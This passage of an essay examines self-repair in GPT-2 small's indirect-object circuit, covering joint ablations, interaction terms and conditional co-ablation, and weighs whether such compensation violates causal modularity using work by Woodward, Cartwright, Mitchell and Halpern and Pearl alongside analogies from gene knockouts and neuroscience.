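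At the same time, a standing coupling makes components less independent in normal operation. If a spare were idle, a researcher could describe the main component correctly without knowing about the spare, and would go wrong only after damaging the model. With counterweights and relays, the components are not separate even in the intact model. Among the 47 units for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate it, the core supplied a median of 39% of a unit's intact contribution, so a researcher who attributes the whole contribution to the unit itself is mistaken even before any ablation.

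This dependence is still limited, because within the natural range the unit's constant and slope stay nearly the same and only the signal it receives changes. A researcher who knew the constant and slope could predict the unit's contribution at an untested dose. The verdict task is also fairly localized, since one or two neurons carry about half of it. A fixed coupling is therefore evidence that the parts interact all the time, but it doesn't imply that the function has no identifiable parts.

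## Measuring how a component and its backups interact

Experimenters who remove components one at a time can underestimate the importance of both a component and its backup, because each compensates when the other is removed. Removing both shows how much they overlap. If $\Delta$ is the drop in the model's score from removing components, the interaction effect of components $A$ and $B$, $\Delta(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$, is positive when removing both lowers the score by more than the sum of the separate drops.

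*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* includes a simple case from GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. The score is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the others.

| Ablated | Loss |
|---|---|
| MLP layer 1 | 0.374 |
| MLP layer 2 | 0.517 |
| The two losses added up | 0.891 |
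| Both layers together | 1.107 |
| Interaction effect | 0.216 |

Layers 1 and 2 each matter more when the other is ablated. Ablating layer 1 does 0.374 of damage when layer 2 is intact and 0.590 when it is ablated. MLP layers 0 and 2, by contrast, have an interaction of −0.391. Layer 2 uses layer 0's output, so it contributes less when layer 0 is ablated, and removing it then does less damage.

### Interactions among more than two parts

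Pairs aren't always enough. Suppose a model has three parts, any one of which can do the job. Removing one or two of them costs nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three costs everything. To capture such cases, researchers define an interaction term for every group $T$ of parts:

$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,\Delta(R).$$

For a pair, this is the formula above. For three parts, it is the loss from removing all three, minus the losses from removing each pair, plus the losses from removing each part alone. In the example, that gives 1. A standard result called Möbius inversion turns the definition around:

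$$\Delta(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T .$$

The loss from ablating any group $M$ is exactly the sum of the terms for all its subgroups, including single parts. The drawback is the number of terms, since eleven heads have 2,047, of which only 55 are for pairs.

How two components interact can also depend on which others are working. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured ten heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, none of them backup heads, under all 1,024 combinations of active and ablated heads. For each pair, they separately recorded the strongest redundancy (the two heads together add less than the sum of their separate contributions) and the strongest synergy (together they add more). Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 showed redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, as expected of two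 routes for detecting the same repeated name. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head, which work in series, averaged 0.383 for synergy and almost nothing for redundancy. Name-mover pairs averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so a single signed number can't describe how name movers interact.

### Removing the name movers and the backup heads together

Gong and colleagues compared joint and separate ablations of the name movers and backup heads. The intact model favoured the right name by 2.57.

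| Heads ablated | Single losses added up | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads does almost twice as much damage as the single-head ablations predict, whereas the damage from ablating random sets of the same size is roughly additive. If we count the name movers as one part and the backup heads as another, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Ablating the backup heads does 0.30 of damage while the name movers are working and 1.02 after they are gone. Within each group, the net interaction is close to zero. A researcher who drew module boundaries around strong interactions would therefore put the name movers and the backup heads in the same module.

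About half of the model's preference for the right name remains even after this ablation, and the right name still gets the higher logit on 71% of prompts. *Mechanistic Tomography* removed the same heads and found that the model then favored the wrong name, so how much the ablation hurts performance depends on the details of the experiment.

### Conditional co-ablation

Measuring 2,047 terms is slow, and a researcher studying a new circuit wouldn't know which heads to include. Gong and colleagues developed a method called conditional co-ablation, which starts from a known set of main heads and looks for others that matter more without them:

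1. Ablate each of the other heads by itself and record how the logits of all tokens change.
2. Ablate all the main heads together.
3. Keep the main heads ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn, and record the further change in the logits.
4. Reduce each recorded change to a single size.
5. For each head, subtract the size from step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

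If $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives that token, the size is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2 ,$$

averaged over prompts, where $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. This is the variance of the logit changes. It ignores a shift that affects all tokens equally, gives most weight to tokens the model considers likely, and doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer.

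The subtraction has an exact meaning in terms of interactions. Let $\delta_u$ be the logit change from ablating head $u$ in the intact model and $\delta_{u|S}$ the change after removal of the main heads $S$. Then

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}} ,$$

because every term without $u$ cancels. With three name movers, the right-hand side has seven terms: three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four. The method gets their sum without measuring any of them separately. The price is that it can't show which terms contribute, and terms with opposite signs may cancel.

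Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads work and 0 when they are ablated. A backup has output $b$ and an irrelevant component has output $n$, and both outputs are 1 in the intact model. The answer's score is

$$q + (1-q)\,b .$$

While $q = 1$, $b$ is multiplied by zero, so neither ablating the backup nor nudging its output changes the score, which stays at 1. The same is true of the irrelevant component, because $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. No method that considers only a component's own output, the effect of small changes to it, and the effect of ablating it alone can tell the backup from the irrelevant component. When $q = 0$, the score equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

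### Finding and testing the backup heads

With the name movers as the main heads in GPT-2 small, this method had a recovery score of 0.941, meaning that a backup head had a 94.1% chance of outranking another head. The best standard importance measure that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the ablation, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758, because it also picks out heads that are important all the time. Only four of the eight backup heads were in the first eight places, so the ranking is less precise at the top than one might expect from a score of 0.941.

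The comparison also favours methods that ablate the name movers, because Wang and colleagues used such ablations to choose the backup heads. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five backups, based only on attention, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

Real backup heads, however, are easier to detect than the one in the proof, if a researcher knows what to look for in the intact model. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name in that model recovers the original eight backups with a score of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93.

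Ablating the wrong heads doesn't reveal the backups. The matched random sets changed the output about as much as the name movers did but scored only about 0.40. Ablating the induction heads did more than four times as much damage as ablating the name movers, yet scored 0.359. Ablating a single name mover is enough for a score of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowers the score to 0.74.

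A head may rank high without carrying out any of the repair. To test whether the eight highest-ranked heads contribute, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze those eight, as they had done with the original backup heads. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the original backups and an average of 0.27 for random sets.

This freezing test counts weaker suppression as well as replacement, so a larger loss does not mean that a method has found better backups. Another ranking, by the change in each head's direct contribution, led to a loss of 1.62, but it repeatedly selected head 10.7. Freezing 10.7 keeps it suppressing "Mary" at full strength, when it would otherwise suppress the name less.

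Gong and colleagues then checked whether the selected heads made an incomplete circuit behave more like the model. They removed the name movers from the full set of heads and from the circuit alone, and measured how far the logit difference fell in each case. The gap between the two falls was 0.47 for the circuit without added heads. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while the gap was 0.50 with random heads added. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30.

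This is good evidence that the added heads supply a missing response, but it doesn't establish that they are the right heads. The cruder ranking without subtraction reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though only one of its eight heads was among the original backups. The test also involves a single ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires a circuit to match the model under every possible ablation.

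### Interaction terms in activation patching

Interactions also affect experiments on one component at a time. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on an original input and a corrupted one, then copies a component's output from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. In noising, the researcher copies an output from the corrupted run into the original run, as in resample ablation, to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher copies an output from the original run into the corrupted run to see what restores it.

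The two directions can give very different results for the same component. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the answer's score, where $r$ is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the original input and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one, and $m$ records the same for the component's output. Denoising measures $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls the pure effect. Noising measures $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$. The difference between them is

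$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0),$$

an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. The usual noising experiment therefore measures a pure effect plus an interaction. In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be as large as the pure effect or larger:

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
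| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 can restore much of the answer by itself, but a working model hardly misses it. Head 5.5 does almost nothing alone, because its signal is useless without the rest of the machinery that detects the repeated name. (Overlap makes this interaction negative, since the component adds less when others are working. In a joint ablation, the same overlap makes the interaction positive, since it increases the joint loss.)

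The interaction disappears if the later computation is affine, meaning that it only takes weighted sums and adds constants. If the score is $2m + 3r$, changing $m$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 whatever $r$ is. If the score is instead the larger of $m$ and $r$, the same change adds 1 when $r$ is 0 and nothing when $r$ is 1. Real transformers are not affine, but the interaction can still be small when the two inputs are similar. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of heads was 0.92 when the corrupted sentences only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when they used unrelated names. The size of the interaction therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of inputs.

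This measure also doesn't show which parts a head interacts with, so a negative interaction may not mean that the head backs up the name movers. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions with the rest of the model, but ablating the name movers changed the importance of three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) by no more than 0.02. Head 10.6 gained 0.10 and head 10.2 gained 0.26. Head 11.2 changed the most, lowering the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raising it by 0.24 after the ablation. As in the dose experiments, the heads that most resemble name movers responded least.

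The interactions also extend beyond the circuit, so even this well-studied circuit's effect does not simply add to that of the rest of the model. Replacing the outputs of its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the right answer when the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

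### Compiled programs as a picture of additivity

The transformer architecture does not make such interactions inevitable. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. The compiled model stores each program variable in its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Attention is also simpler than in a trained model. Compiled models use hard attention, in which a yes-or-no condition determines where a head attends (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026).

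Researchers know the circuits of these models in advance, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses them as a basis for testing interpretability methods. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured interactions in all 129 compiled programs in the *InterpBench* repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. The effects of components in these 99 programs therefore add up almost exactly, which is the simplest form of modularity.

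The other 30 programs keep their variables just as separate, but some of their operations combine two variables that the input change affects, for example by comparing two counts. The effect of changing one count then depends on the other. An interaction at the output therefore doesn't prove that two parts are entangled, because it may arise in a later step that combines their results.

Training can also produce a cleanly separated circuit if the objective requires one, which the ordinary language-modeling objective does not. *InterpBench* includes a six-layer transformer trained to perform a simplified version of the indirect-object task with a prescribed circuit. Training continued until changes to components outside the circuit never altered the output on the validation data.

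### Distinguishing an OR from a gated backup

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by sorting a circuit's connections according to the gates they feed into. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an adder sums them. Noising finds all the connections into AND gates and adders, while denoising finds all those into OR gates and adders, so comparing the results separates the three types. In the indirect-object circuit, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function and the AND gates joined components with different functions, as the overlapping-modules reading would predict.

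But the sorting depends on effects at the output, and these can be identical for two quite different arrangements. Take two components, A and B, where A writes 1 in the intact model:

- In an OR arrangement, B also writes 1, and a later component passes on the larger of the two values.
- In a gated backup, B writes only what is missing, $1 - A$, and the two outputs add.
- In erasure, B writes $-0.7A$, and the two outputs again add.

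| Arrangement | Score, intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction | B's output before and after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Gated backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| Erasure | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7, then 0 |

No combination of ablations can distinguish the OR from the gated backup if the experimenter records only the score. Conditional co-ablation would rank B equally high in both. The formula in the proof about dormant backups, $q + (1-q)b$, is an OR. The backup's output stays at 1 throughout, and only its effect on the answer changes. A and B could be separate modules and still interact in this way.

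The choice of score can even produce an OR. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the logit difference between two names. Removing one lowers the difference by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10, so there is no interaction. Measured as a probability, the preference for the right name falls from almost 100% to 99.3% without one head and to 50% without both. By this measure the heads appear to back each other up, although neither responds to the other.

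To tell the arrangements apart, an experimenter has to check whether removing A changes B's output. B's output stays the same in the OR and rises in the gated backup. It also changes in erasure, but in that case removing B from the intact model raises the score. Head 11.2 combines the patterns of erasure and gated backup.

The backup heads of GPT-2 small change their own output when the name movers are removed. As Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one by one, the average length of the backups' output vectors rose to 1.03, 1.08 and 1.15 times its original value. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 receive nothing from the ablated heads, so the other six must have changed by more than this on average. The group's direct contribution to the answer roughly tripled over the same range, far more than the increase in vector length, so the heads must also have changed what they wrote. For 9.0 and 9.7, any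 gain in importance has to come from later in the network, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports tiny gains of 0.009 and 0.028.

These results rule out the possibility that the name movers and all their backups work independently and their effects combine only at the output. They don't rule out separable modules, because two separate pumps in a cellar would pass the same test if the second started when the first stopped.

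Unlike the pump, the backup heads as a group don't seem to have a switch. The dose experiments left this open because they disturbed only two of the three name movers. Gong and colleagues weakened all three together, a quarter at a time, and the length of the backups' output rose in nearly equal steps, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original value. These figures average over eight heads and many prompts, so a single head such as 10.6 could switch on late. But most of the group's response must come from a coupling that already operates in the intact model.

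## Whether compensation violates causal modularity

The effects of the name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small aren't additive, so these heads clearly fail the simplest test of modularity. But causal modularity requires only that an experimenter can override the rule for one component without altering the rules for the others. A component's contribution can change while its rule stays the same, so self-repair may be compatible with this kind of modularity.

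### The condition and Cartwright's objection

The best-known defenders of the condition are the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, quotes Woodward's 2008 definition. A system of equations is modular if each equation still holds when someone changes its right-hand variables, at least within some range. It must also be possible to set any equation's left-hand variable in a way that breaks only that equation. For example, lighting kerosene overrides only the rule for a gas grill's flame.

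Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, linked such ideas to the causal Markov condition, a principle used to infer causes from statistics. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can provide more information about it. They argued that anyone who holds that causes are a means of manipulating their effects must accept this principle. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that their proof is invalid. This part of the dispute matters less for transformers, because their code already shows which components can affect which.

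Cartwright's objection to modularity itself does matter. Her 2001 paper separates two ways in which a system might be modular. In the first, there is a possible system just like it, except that a new law fixes the value of one effect. In the second, each effect in the existing system has its own cause, which influences no other effect. Cartwright argues against the second version. Besides the toaster whose rack is bolted to its lever, she mentions a bomb that nobody can defuse and a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can disturb one stage without disturbing them all. If modularity were essential to causation, either such devices would be impossible or their stages would not cause one another. She considers the philosopher Arthur Fine's suggestion that defenders of modularity confuse what makes a causal claim true with what makes it easy to test.

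In normal use, a transformer isn't modular in the sense Cartwright attacks, because the input text determines the output of every head, so no head has a cause of its own. But an ablation makes it modular in the other sense, because the experimenter's code creates a slightly different system in which one component's output is a constant and all the others compute the same functions as before. No component is connected to another in a way that would prevent this. So even if Cartwright is right that many causal systems are not modular, ablation would still be a legitimate way to study this one.

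### Fixed rules and changing values

A small model shows how compensation can occur without any rule changing. Let $A$ be a main head's contribution to the right name's score, $B$ a backup head's contribution, and $Y$ the score itself. The input $u$ is 1 when the text contains a name to copy.

$$A = 2u, \qquad B = 1.5u - 0.5A, \qquad Y = A + B .$$

With $u = 1$, the equations give these values:

| Intervention | $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
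|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Set $A$ to 0 and hold $B$ at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating the main head removes a contribution of 2, but the score falls by only 1 because the backup head restores half of the loss. The backup's contribution triples, but the equations for $B$ and $Y$ are the same in every row where nobody overrides $B$. Modularity would fail if setting $A$ to 0 also changed one of these equations, for example by turning the 1.5 into 2.5. In a transformer, such numbers come from the weights, and an ablation overwrites an output without changing any weights.

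Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, makes the same point about machines in general. In a Rube Goldberg contraption, cutting a string may stop a toy bus from rolling down a ramp, so every later stage fails to run. The contraption is still modular if pushing the bus by hand sets off the remaining stages as usual. Woodward adds that modularity doesn't require effects to be additive. Striking a match has a different effect without oxygen, but a match that ignites will still light the fire. The interaction between the name movers and their backups therefore doesn't violate modularity either.

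A researcher who leaves a variable out of an equation can easily mistake compensation for a broken rule. In the intact model $A$ always equals $2u$, so the backup's equation simplifies to $B = 0.5u$. Someone who had studied only intact runs might take this for the head's rule, then ablate the main head and find that $B$ is $1.5u$ instead of the predicted $0.5u$. For this reason, Woodward treats modularity as a feature of how we represent a system, and one representation may be modular while another is not.

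Researchers can misread the final normalisation in the same way. If they treat its divisor as a constant, an ablation seems to change how strongly every remaining component affects the logit. If they model the divisor as a variable that depends on the whole residual stream, the ablation changes the divisor's value but not the rules for computing the divisor or the logit.

This reply is correct, but it proves very little about transformers. A later component can respond to an ablation only through its inputs, so any response counts as the same rule applied to new inputs. A network with fixed weights therefore passes the test however much it self-repairs. Even a transformer with random weights would pass, though it has no useful modules, so passing is not evidence for separable functions.

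### Gene knockouts and rules that change

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has argued that biological systems often violate modularity. Her evidence comes from gene knockouts, in which researchers disable a gene in embryonic stem cells and breed animals that lack it. Boone reports her estimate that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, though other estimates are 10% to 15%. A spare copy of the gene could explain some of these results. When an animal seems normal even without any copies, Mitchell thinks the genetic network may have reorganised itself. Removing one gene would then change how the others interact, so researchers could not disrupt the network's parts independently. She concludes that biology needs new accounts of causation.

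Woodward accepts part of this. He considers a hypothetical network, proposed by the biologist Ralph Greenspan, in which knocking out one gene removes some links between other genes and creates new ones. He agrees that, to that extent, a description of the original network would not be modular. Whether real gene networks behave like this is an empirical question.

Boone doubts that the missing effects show as much as Mitchell suggests. A knockout may have effects that nobody has looked for. When the German Mouse Clinic ran standard tests on more than 80 lines of knockout mice, it found previously unknown traits in 95% of them. Mice lacking one hormone receptor had seemed normal until researchers made them swim for an unrelated stress test. They stayed wet unusually long because their coats held nearly twice as much water as normal, which led the researchers to a gland defect. Ablation studies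 can miss effects in a similar way, since the logit difference between two names can stay the same while the scores of other tokens change.

Boone's main reply concerns cases where compensation is real. Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, fire in bursts that depend on a small net inflow of current. In experiments Boone describes, Swensen and Bean (2005) reduced the sodium current with a fast-acting toxin. Bursting continued because the weaker sodium current changed the shape of the electrical spikes, which roughly halved the outward potassium currents. The potassium channels followed the same rules for responding to voltage and calcium, but the values of those inputs had changed. Self-repair in a transformer closely resembles this, and Boone's reply applies to it equally well.

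Mice without the gene for one of the sodium channels compensated differently. Their Purkinje cells had larger calcium currents, and the calcium entering a cell triggered less potassium current than normal. Boone argues that this is also compatible with modularity, because the knockout caused all these changes. But the definition requires an intervention to leave the other equations unchanged, and here the knockout changed the relationship between calcium and potassium current.

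A biologist could restore modularity by treating the strength of that relationship as another variable, with its own rule for how it adjusts over days or weeks. Boone suggests that the cell's activity probably drives the adjustment, but the exact mechanism is unknown. The larger model might well be modular, but the original model, which describes a cell from one spike to the next, would still be wrong about a mouse that grew up without the gene. Mitchell is therefore right about the original model, but it doesn't follow that we need a new concept of causation. Boone concedes that a set of causal relationships may be modular only on a particular timescale.

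Self-repair in a transformer happens during the same forward pass as the ablation, and no weights change. A spider that loses a leg, by contrast, walks badly until its motor patterns adjust. The closest equivalent to a knockout would be to train a model from scratch without a certain head, or to remove the head and continue training. The rules of the other heads could then change, as head 10.10's did when further training turned it from a backup into something like a name mover. Mitchell's argument could apply to such experiments, but almost all the evidence for self-repair comes from models with fixed weights.

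### What lesion studies assume

Ablation studies resemble an older method in neuropsychology, in which researchers infer how a normal mind works from what patients can no longer do after brain damage. In the 1980s the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind this method. One is that a damaged system is the normal system with some operations removed or impaired and no new ones added.

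In 1994, Martha Farah criticised a related assumption, which she called locality. It holds that the undamaged parts go on working as before, so a selective deficit points directly to the damaged part. One of her counterexamples was a small neural network in which separate groups of units stored what things look like and what they are for. Knowledge of living things depended more on appearance. Damage to the visual units also made it harder for the network to retrieve facts about what living things do, because the undamaged units had relied on support from the visual ones. A researcher who assumed locality might have concluded that the network had a separate store for living things.

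Farah's network and a transformer under ablation both keep their remaining connections unchanged, so locality can fail in a system that is causally modular. The assumptions fare differently in transformers:

| Assumption | Result under ablation |
|---|---|
| Damage adds no new operations | True, because the weights stay the same |
| The remaining parts work as before | True of their rules, but often false of their outputs |
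| The deficit equals the part's normal contribution | Often false: GPT-2 small's name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them cost only 0.28 |

Even the first row needs some care, because unchanged weights can produce new behaviour if an ablation creates internal states that normal text never would. Caramazza's assumption is then true of the machinery but helps little in working out what the machinery normally does.

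Woodward notes that biologists depend on similar assumptions. Davidson and colleagues mapped the gene network that guides early development in sea urchins by disrupting genes one at a time and recording the effects on the other genes. To learn about the intact network from such disruptions, they had to assume that the other components kept working the same way.

Unlike neuropsychologists, researchers who study transformers can correct for failures of locality. They can hold other components at their outputs from the intact run, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, so that the rest of the model behaves as locality assumes.

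### Which head caused the answer

A lesion can also mislead researchers about which component was responsible for an answer. The natural test is counterfactual. One event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on this test in 1973. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most causal research on neural networks assumes this test and inherits its known problems.

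Overdetermination occurs when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, the counterfactual test implies that neither throw broke it. Mueller gives a neural version in which two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Either neuron alone can push the third close to its maximum, so removing just one has little effect and a researcher may discard both.

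Preemption is less symmetrical. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, because the main component keeps the backup from having its usual effect. He says that ordinary ablation would find the main component but miss the backup. This is true only if compensation is partial. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the main component doesn't change the output either, and researchers miss both. In GPT-2 small, ablating all three name movers lowers performance so little that they would be easy to overlook without measurements of direct effect.

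The classification also doesn't fit every kind of compensation. A head like 10.6 can copy the name on its own, so it could be a preempted cause, but a counterweight that still opposes the answer after the ablation is more like a preventer, such as someone who had been trying to catch Suzy's rock.

Lewis tried to handle preemption by counting an event as a cause if a chain of dependences leads from it to the effect. Mueller objects that the last event in such a chain doesn't always depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. The same can happen in a network when a component triggers a response that cancels the component's effect. A researcher who traces a connection from one head to a second, and from the second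 to the answer, can't assume that the answer depends on the first head.

Mueller thinks that missing a few causes matters, because a model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablating components one at a time would miss the redundantly stored kinds in particular. Testing every combination of components is impossible, so he recommends searching step by step for sets of components that matter together. He also recommends both ablating and activating components, so that a component could count as a cause if ablating it weakens a behaviour or if activating it produces the behaviour.

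Neither removal nor injection is sufficient on its own, as the differences between noising and denoising show. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Mueller co-authored, reports that removal understates the role of the name movers, while injection almost entirely misses the duplicate-token and previous-token heads.

### Holding the backup at its actual value

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that deals with preemption more directly. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while some other variables were held at their actual values. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts.

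The small model from earlier shows how this works. Suppose the wrong name scores 1, so the right name wins if $Y$ is above 1, and the only alternative for each head is to write nothing. In the intact model $Y$ is 2.5. Without the main head it is 1.5, so the right name still wins and the main head fails the simple counterfactual test. But if we remove the main head while holding the backup at the 0.5 it wrote in the intact model, $Y$ falls to 0.5 and the wrong name wins, so the main head is a cause of the right answer. Removing the backup leaves $Y$ at 2, whether or not we hold the main head at its actual value, so the right name still wins and the backup is not a cause.

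In cases of overdetermination, what counts as a cause depends on the version of the definition. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version also allows tests in which other variables take values they didn't actually have. Suzy's throw then counts as a cause, because the bottle's shattering would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. The 2015 version counts the two throws together as the cause and each throw as a part of it. Philosophers still disagree about the whole approach. In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) propose an alternative that starts from a causal model containing no information about whether the effect occurs. They argue that it handles more cases than any account that looks for dependence under special conditions.

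Interpretability researchers already use a test very close to Halpern's when they measure a component's direct effect, because they also keep every other component as it was. By this measure, the name movers in GPT-2 small account for nearly all of the model's preference for the right name, even though the model largely recovers without them.

Freezing the other components is less helpful when later components compensate by suppressing less. If an erasing neuron cancels most of what an earlier component writes, the direct effect correctly measures what that component wrote but overstates how much it helped the model. The total effect is the right measure of that help.

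### What survives of the argument

The argument from self-repair assumes that ablating one clean module would leave the contributions of the others unchanged. Causal modularity requires only that their rules stay the same, so the argument fails against it, at least in networks with fixed weights. The argument does succeed against locality, and therefore against inferring a component's normal contribution directly from the damage caused by removing it.

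Causal modularity is a more demanding test when researchers apply it to short descriptions of components instead of to the full calculations. The description "Head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name" fits the intact model well, but it fails once the name movers are removed, because the head then raises the logit difference. The description "Head 10.7 suppresses tokens that earlier components predict" still explains why the head opposes the right name less after that removal. Whether a short description still works after damage elsewhere depends on what the model learned, so it can fail the test even though the weights never change.

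## Spare copies, overlapping parts or distributed function

An ablated transformer keeps its weights, but we can't tell from this what kind of parts compensate for the loss. Biologists face the same question when an organism copes with the loss of a gene. The organism might have a spare copy of the gene, a different gene that can do the same job, or many genes with other jobs that each adjust a little.

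### Three explanations from biology

In 2005 the biologist Andreas Wagner asked whether organisms survive mutations more through redundancy or through distributed robustness. Redundancy means that an organism can do without a gene because its genome contains a backup copy. In distributed robustness, many different parts contribute to a function, and the system keeps working after losing one of them even though no other part is a copy of it.

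Researchers have deleted nearly all of yeast's genes one at a time, and the results provide evidence for both redundancy and distributed robustness. Weitzman's *Generating robustness* describes a 2003 analysis by Gu and colleagues, who found that deleting a gene was less often lethal if the yeast had a duplicate of it. Duplicates therefore seem to act as backups. But between 40% and 77% of the yeast genes whose loss has only weak effects have no duplicate. Some of these genes produce enzymes, and when one enzyme is missing, the cell often sends its chemicals through other reactions. Wagner also considered duplicates that have come to do different things. He concluded that distributed robustness is at least as important as redundancy, though biologists still disagree about how much duplicates contribute.

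A gene can also seem dispensable because the organism isn't using it, which explains about half of the apparently dispensable metabolic genes in yeast growing on glucose. Studies of self-repair mostly avoid mistaking unused components for replaceable ones by measuring a component's direct effect before ablating it, which shows that it was contributing.

The third explanation is degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described in a 2001 review as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. *Degeneracy* (2010) adds that such elements are interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) describe an experiment on two neural circuits that drive the gastric mill, the grinding teeth in a crab's stomach. The circuits produced equivalent activity at first.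 They diverged under one disturbance, which exact copies would not have done, and stayed indistinguishable under another. Paclet and Duprat conclude that to establish degeneracy, researchers have to find several ways to produce the same output and also test them under conditions other than those in which they were equivalent.

The terminology is not settled. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed robustness" as another name for degeneracy, but the difference between them matters for modularity. A degenerate part can do the lost part's job, so it could still be a separable module with several uses. In distributed robustness, no single remaining part could do that job.

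Applied to transformers, the three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Redundancy | Degeneracy | Distributed robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the substitutes do the lost part's job? | yes | yes, in some conditions | no single part does |
| Do they have other jobs? | no, or the same ones as the lost part | yes, different ones | yes |
| How many parts respond? | few | usually few | many |
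| Does merging the parts give a separable unit? | yes, a small one | yes, but its parts also serve other functions | only if the unit is very large |

### Whether the substitutes do the same job

No two attention heads in a trained model have the same weights, so a strict definition of "copy" would rule out redundancy. Paclet and Duprat point out that no two pools of motor neurons are identical either, and therefore compare parts by their effects on the output. This approach is also sensible for attention heads.

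By this standard, heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 in GPT-2 small are good candidates for spare copies, because they resemble the name movers and come late enough to respond to them. Chen and colleagues' results also support redundancy, because when either of two components was sufficient, both almost always had the same function.

Redundancy describes a few heads reasonably well, but most of the recovery is harder to explain this way. The three candidates barely responded in the dose experiments, and head 11.2, which responded more, had not been a copy. About half of the recovery came from outside the eight backup heads, some of it probably from weaker suppression, which doesn't replace anything.

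### Whether the substitutes have other jobs

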